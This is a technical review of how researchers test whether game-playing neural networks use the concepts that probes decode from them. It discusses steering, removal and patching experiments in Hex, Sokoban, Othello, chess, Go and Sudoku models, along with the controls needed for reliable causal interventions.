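The last column of the table never changes because of how the agent searches. To choose one move, the agent runs its network on the current position and on most of the other positions in its 64-node tree. Researchers must choose whether to edit the network only when it evaluates the current position or for every position it evaluates.

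An edit at the current position changes only the raw policy that starts the search. The search still gets its other evaluations from the unedited network and uses the rules to recognise a finished game. Under the earlier simplification, in which the search draws a move from the raw policy in each of 63 rounds, it would almost certainly try d5 even if reversal had cut that move's probability to 0.20, and a single try would reveal the immediate win. Even at a probability of 0.01, the search would have a 47% chance of finding it.

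If the edit changes the raw policy but not the chosen move, the network uses the encoded concept to propose moves, but the agent does not need it to choose its move on that board. Researchers could measure how much search the concept saves by reducing the number of nodes searched and recording how many the edited agent needs to find d5 again.

Editing every position tests whether the agent needs the concept at all. This can also change the chosen move by distorting the value estimates or by steering the search away from good continuations. It would still not change the outcome in the bridge example, because a completed chain ends the game and the rules determine its value. Researchers would need positions in which a 64-node tree cannot reach the win, such as those with larger templates.

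Reversal is unsuitable for this kind of edit because it flips the sign of the score at every position, which would insert the bridge signal wherever it was absent. Removal, or setting the score to the same negative number everywhere, avoids this problem.

The effect of a single edited move may also appear only later in the game. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language models that play against one another, notes that a changed action alters the history behind every later decision, so its experiments keep the edit in place and regenerate the play that follows. In Hex, that would mean playing each game to the end with the edited network and comparing its win rate with the normal agent's.

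### Steering a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the clearest experiments of this kind on other games. It studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid with walls. The agent learned by reinforcement learning and has no separate search procedure, so any change in its moves must come from its network.

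The network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, with "never" as a possible answer for both. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for the square in question and performed far better than probes trained on the raw board.

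To intervene, the researchers added the probe's weights for the desired answer to the numbers for the chosen square:

g → g + w.

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. The unedited agent takes the short route. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 25 levels of each type, each in eight rotated or reflected versions, for a total of 200 per type.

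Steering the agent's own path succeeded on 94.6% of levels in the first layer, 90.1% in the second and 98.8% in the third. Vectors from random probes, scaled to a similar length, succeeded on 28% to 34%. Steering a box succeeded less often, on 56.2% of levels in the first layer and 80.6% in the third, compared with 31.5% and 4.1% for random vectors.

These results are stronger evidence than a fall in performance would be, because many changes could make an agent play badly but few would make it solve the puzzle by a particular longer route. The random vectors still succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. In the third layer, five random probes steered the agent's path with a mean success rate of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have succeeded on well over half of the levels. A control that used only one random direction could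 therefore have been very misleading.

The method would need some adapting for Jones's Hex networks. In the Sokoban network, every square has its own 32 numbers, so the researchers could add the same vector at any square. A fully connected layer doesn't have a separate set of numbers for each cell, so researchers would have to find a separate direction for each of the 81 cells and check that editing the direction for d5, for example, affected d5 and not some other cell.

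### Changing the board inside an Othello network

The best-known experiments of this kind use Othello, in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip their opponent's. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network similar to a language model to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far, without ever showing it the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that a small nonlinear probe could still determine the contents of individual squares from the network's middle layers, with an error rate of about 2%.

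Li's team then tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted the activations until the probe's prediction for one square changed, for example from a black disc to a white one, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The two largely matched, even when no real game could have produced that board.

Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a simpler version of the same representation. Linear probes had done poorly at classifying discs as black or white, but worked well at classifying them as the current player's or the opponent's. Adding the probes' directions to the network's activations, or subtracting them, also changed the predicted moves.

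In Hex, it could matter whether a probe is trained to detect bridges by color or by whose turn it is. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* describes extracting the first layer's cell embeddings "for the current player", which suggests that the network's input distinguishes the player to move from the opponent. If so, a probe for black bridges trained on positions with either player to move might find a weak direction, and editing it might have little effect. A probe for the current player's bridges would be better.

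The Othello network learned which moves are legal, but not which ones win. Experiments on it show that a network can use a board state that can be decoded from it to apply the rules. They do not show that an agent uses a strategic pattern to choose a good move.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero resembles the Hex agent more closely. It learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and normally combines its network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner and colleagues, investigated whether the network takes future moves into account without search.

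Jenner's team ran the network on a chess puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered version into the original run and measured the change in the log-odds of the correct move. The two boards had to be similar because otherwise the copied activations would have carried many differences at once, and the team could not have learned anything specific about future moves. In the middle layers, copying the activations for the square the player would move to two turns later had an unusually large effect.

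In a plain, fully connected Hex network, researchers have to copy only part of a layer's activations from the other board. Everything after the layer depends only on those activations, so copying all of them would make the network reproduce its output for the other board and would not work as a test. The probe's direction is a natural choice of what to copy in a network without separate activations for each cell.

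Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) extended the chess experiment in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They collected 8,648 puzzles for which the network seemed to find the correct move in an intermediate layer but chose another move in the end. To see the intermediate choices, they skipped the contribution of the later layers and converted the intermediate activations directly into move probabilities.

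Future moves still affected the network's output on these puzzles. In one example, cutting a single connection that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting this connection had a larger effect than cutting the 4,095 others in the same group all at once. Probes could also identify the later move with up to 79% accuracy.

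Sandmann and colleagues then looked for whatever was outweighing this information. Late layers seemed to favour safe moves, so they pushed the activations in a direction that reduced the effect of the opponent's threats on the network's play. This recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000, the network solved 519 more puzzles with the best version of the edit, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

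Information can thus be decodable and affect the output without deciding the move. On these puzzles, a test that recorded only the chosen move would have missed the effect of look-ahead, because the network was already choosing the wrong move. Similarly, encoding that a Hex cell is dead might lower the probability of playing there, but not by enough to prevent the move.

The chess study also shows that search can hide the network's failures. On the same puzzles, the search used in training put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. With enough search, the full engine found the solutions that the network alone had missed.

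### A Go agent built around concepts

*Prism* (2026) builds concepts into a Go agent, which avoids the problem of finding them. The agent assigns each position to one of a set of learned concepts and chooses its move through that assignment. When the researchers replaced the assigned concept with another, the move changed in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. This confirms that the assignments affect the agent's moves, but such an effect is much more likely in an agent designed to choose moves through concepts than in a network where a probe happens to find one.

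The study's other experiment replaced the agent's moves with random ones whenever a given concept was active. For the most common concept, active in 33.0% of positions, the win rate against the program GnuGo fell by 9.4 percentage points. For a concept active in 15.4% of positions, it fell by 48.2 points, from 100% to 51.8%. A concept's frequency is therefore a poor guide to its importance. But random moves also remove the effect of everything else the agent has learned about those positions, so the experiment mainly measures where good moves matter most.

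### Decodable concepts with no measurable effect

A search of arXiv found no game-playing agent in which researchers had decoded a concept and then shown that it had no effect on play. The nearest case is in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026), which studies a network that improves its solution to a Sudoku or a maze over repeated steps. The network learned from correct solutions rather than by playing.

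Linear probes could tell whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule with about 88% accuracy, and whether a maze solution contained a valid path with up to 95.7%. Rodrigues and Kang removed each probe's direction from the activations z with the formula

z − (z·ŵ) ŵ,

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. The effect on performance was small and about the same as that of removing random directions. By contrast, setting one of the model's two internal states to zero at every step reduced the number of valid maze paths by 32.5 percentage points.

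Unlike the removal formula above, this one ignores the probe's constant b, so the probe's score becomes b on every input instead of zero. If b were −4, the probe would classify every edited board as lacking the concept. Both formulas erase the differences between boards along w, but they leave the activations at different points along w, which could affect the later layers differently.

The result fits the description "decodable but unused", but there are other explanations. The model might store the same information along several directions, so that removing one does little. Rodrigues and Kang favour an explanation of this kind. They also decomposed the activations into thousands of features and removed 50 at a time. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40, so no small group seemed especially important. The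 probe scores may also be less impressive than they look. Most cells in a nearly finished Sudoku may break no rule, so always guessing the more common answer could be quite accurate, and the main results table does not give that accuracy.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar separation in a language model answering true-or-false questions. Removing features that matched only the probe's direction changed the probe's reading by 0.24 on a relative scale. Removing features that also influenced the output changed the reading by 0.05 but flipped far more answers. A large change in a probe's reading therefore does not prove that an edit has reached the information the network uses.

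### Edits that damage other features

The idea of removing a concept to see whether a model needs it comes from amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced for language models in 2021. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) sets out the method in four steps. Researchers first confirm that a probe can decode the concept. They then remove the concept and measure the fall in performance. For comparison, they also remove the same number of random directions. Finally, they give the model the correct labels to see whether its performance recovers.

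Elazar's team trained a probe, removed its direction, and repeated this on what remained until no probe worked. This method can also remove a lot of other information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT, a language model that predicted words with 94.1% accuracy before any edit. Removing information about grammatical relations took 779 directions and reduced accuracy to 8.7%. But removing 779 random directions reduced it further, to 4.7%, so the drop doesn't show whether BERT used grammar.

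Mean projection, a more precise method, finds directions by comparing the average activations of each class. It needed to remove only 41 directions, which lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions. Accuracy rose to 96.8% when the researchers supplied the correct grammatical labels. A concept with two classes, such as "bridge" and "no bridge", would need only one direction.

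An invented example shows why a probe's own weights can be a bad direction to intervene along. Suppose two activations are h = (c + n, n), where c is 1 if there is a bridge and 0 if there is not, and n is an unrelated feature. The weights w = (1, −1) recover c perfectly, because (c + n) − n = c. To remove a bridge along w, researchers would subtract half of w, which changes (1 + n, n) to (n + ½, n + ½). The result encodes no bridge, but n has increased by one half. If n is equally common on boards with and without a bridge, the difference between the class averages is (1, 0), and subtracting it gives (n, n), which removes the bridge without changing n.

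The basic control is to edit many random directions, moving the activations as far as the bridge edit does. Matching only the number of directions is not enough, because removing a random direction may move the activations much less than removing the bridge signal does. In a layer with 512 activations, a random direction carries on average 1/512 of the squared length of h. Researchers should also edit a concept that is decodable but irrelevant to the move, such as the stray white stone on h8. If that edit lowers the log-odds of d5 as much as the bridge edit does, the effect is not specific to bridges.

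Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, added a direct check on the edit itself. They trained separate probes, on different data from those used for the edit, to measure two things. Completeness is how fully the edit changes the target concept. The other measure, which the paper calls selectivity, is how well the edit leaves other concepts alone. It has nothing to do with the selectivity of a probe on scrambled boards, so "specificity" is a clearer name for it here. Both run from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean is the edit's reliability:

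2 × completeness × specificity / (completeness + specificity).

One comparison of six intervention methods on BERT used sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. In the final layer, the best method for switching a subject between singular and plural had a completeness of 1.00, a specificity of 0.72 and a reliability of 0.83. The repeated removal used in amnesic probing had a completeness of 0.33, a specificity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46. No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear edits worked better in the first nine layers and linear ones in the last three. Long-term Hex concepts are clearest in the middle layers, so a linear edit may not be enough to change them.

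*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a new intervention method achieved perfect completeness on two language models and was more reliable than three existing methods on nearly all tests. Nobody seems to have applied these measures of completeness and reliability to a network that plays board games.

### Activations that no board would produce

Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scored so badly because it may produce activations that correspond to no possible input. The subject of an English sentence, for example, must be either singular or plural. The later layers have never received anything like them, so their responses may reveal little about normal behaviour. The probes used to check the removal may also fail on these activations, which could make the removal look less complete than it is.

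Hex has the same problem. A board either has an intruded bridge around d5 or it does not, so if real boards give scores near 18 or −18, a score of 0 represents neither kind. Reversal and patching produce more realistic scores, and with patching the new score comes from an actual board. Patching can still create an impossible combination, though. The edited activations might indicate that there is no bridge but also that both stones and the intrusion are in place.

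Researchers can check for this by measuring the distance from the edited activations to those of the nearest real boards, and comparing it with the usual distance between the activations of neighboring real boards. They can also vary the size of the edit. A gradual change in the log-odds of d5 would be reassuring, but a sudden collapse at large edit sizes would suggest that the network had stopped working normally.

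Trying many edit sizes creates another risk, because the best one may look good by chance. Sandmann and colleagues therefore chose the strength of each edit on half of their puzzles and tested it on the other half. They did the same for 50 random directions. This comparison was essential because their most successful edit was large, about half as long as a typical activation vector.

### When an edit has no effect

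A null result can mean that the network does not use the concept, or that the edit did not remove every encoding of it. Suppose a layer encodes the bridge along two directions, and later layers respond if either signal is present. A probe may rely mainly on one direction. Removing that direction leaves the other intact, so the agent plays as before.

Researchers can check whether the removal was complete by training a new probe on the edited activations. If the probe can still decode the bridge, they should remove the remaining directions too. After each removal, they should repeat the control with the same number of random directions, because every extra removal increases the risk of damaging the network.

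Even if an edit completely removes the bridge concept from a layer, later layers may work it out again from the stone positions, which the edited layer still encodes. Researchers should therefore also run probes on the later layers. If the concept reappears there, they can repeat the edit in each of those layers.

In the final layer there is no room for such a recovery. If the policy output is a single linear step, the effect of the edit is simple to calculate. Let q be the weights that turn the final activations into the score for d5. Removal changes that score by

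−((w·h + b) / |w|²) (q·w).

If q·w is zero, the edit cannot change the score for d5, however accurate the probe is. A large effect in this layer would not be very informative either, because a probe there may only detect the move the agent is about to play. Edits in earlier layers provide better evidence.

For a null result to be informative, the test must also have been able to detect an effect. Copying in all of a layer's activations from the matched board gives a useful upper limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that this changes the log-odds of d5 by 3, while editing the bridge signal changes them by 0.1. The signal then accounts for little of the difference between the boards. Averaging over more boards makes smaller effects detectable. If the effect of the edit in this example varied from board to board with a standard deviation of 1, an average over 300 boards would have a margin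 of error of about 0.11, small enough to rule out a large average effect but not a very small one.

### Which Hex networks could researchers use?

Jones's agents are the obvious candidates for an intervention because researchers already have probe and behavioural results for them. Lovering and colleagues describe the agents as publicly available and have released their own code, including the programs that generate the boards. The four agents they tested differ in depth, so others could check whether an intervention has the same effect in each. Their whole study took about 24 hours on a graphics card. Intervening on a few hundred boards requires no retraining and should take much less time.

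KataHex, Zhiyang Hang's adaptation of the Go program KataGo for Hex, is a stronger and more recent option. The *katagomo* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a Hex release from January 2025. Hang describes the program as probably the strongest for several games, including Hex. KataGo's networks are convolutional and keep separate activations for each cell of the board, so researchers could add a vector at a chosen cell, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. They would have to train new probes first, and the results would apply to KataHex, not to the agent in the 2022 study.
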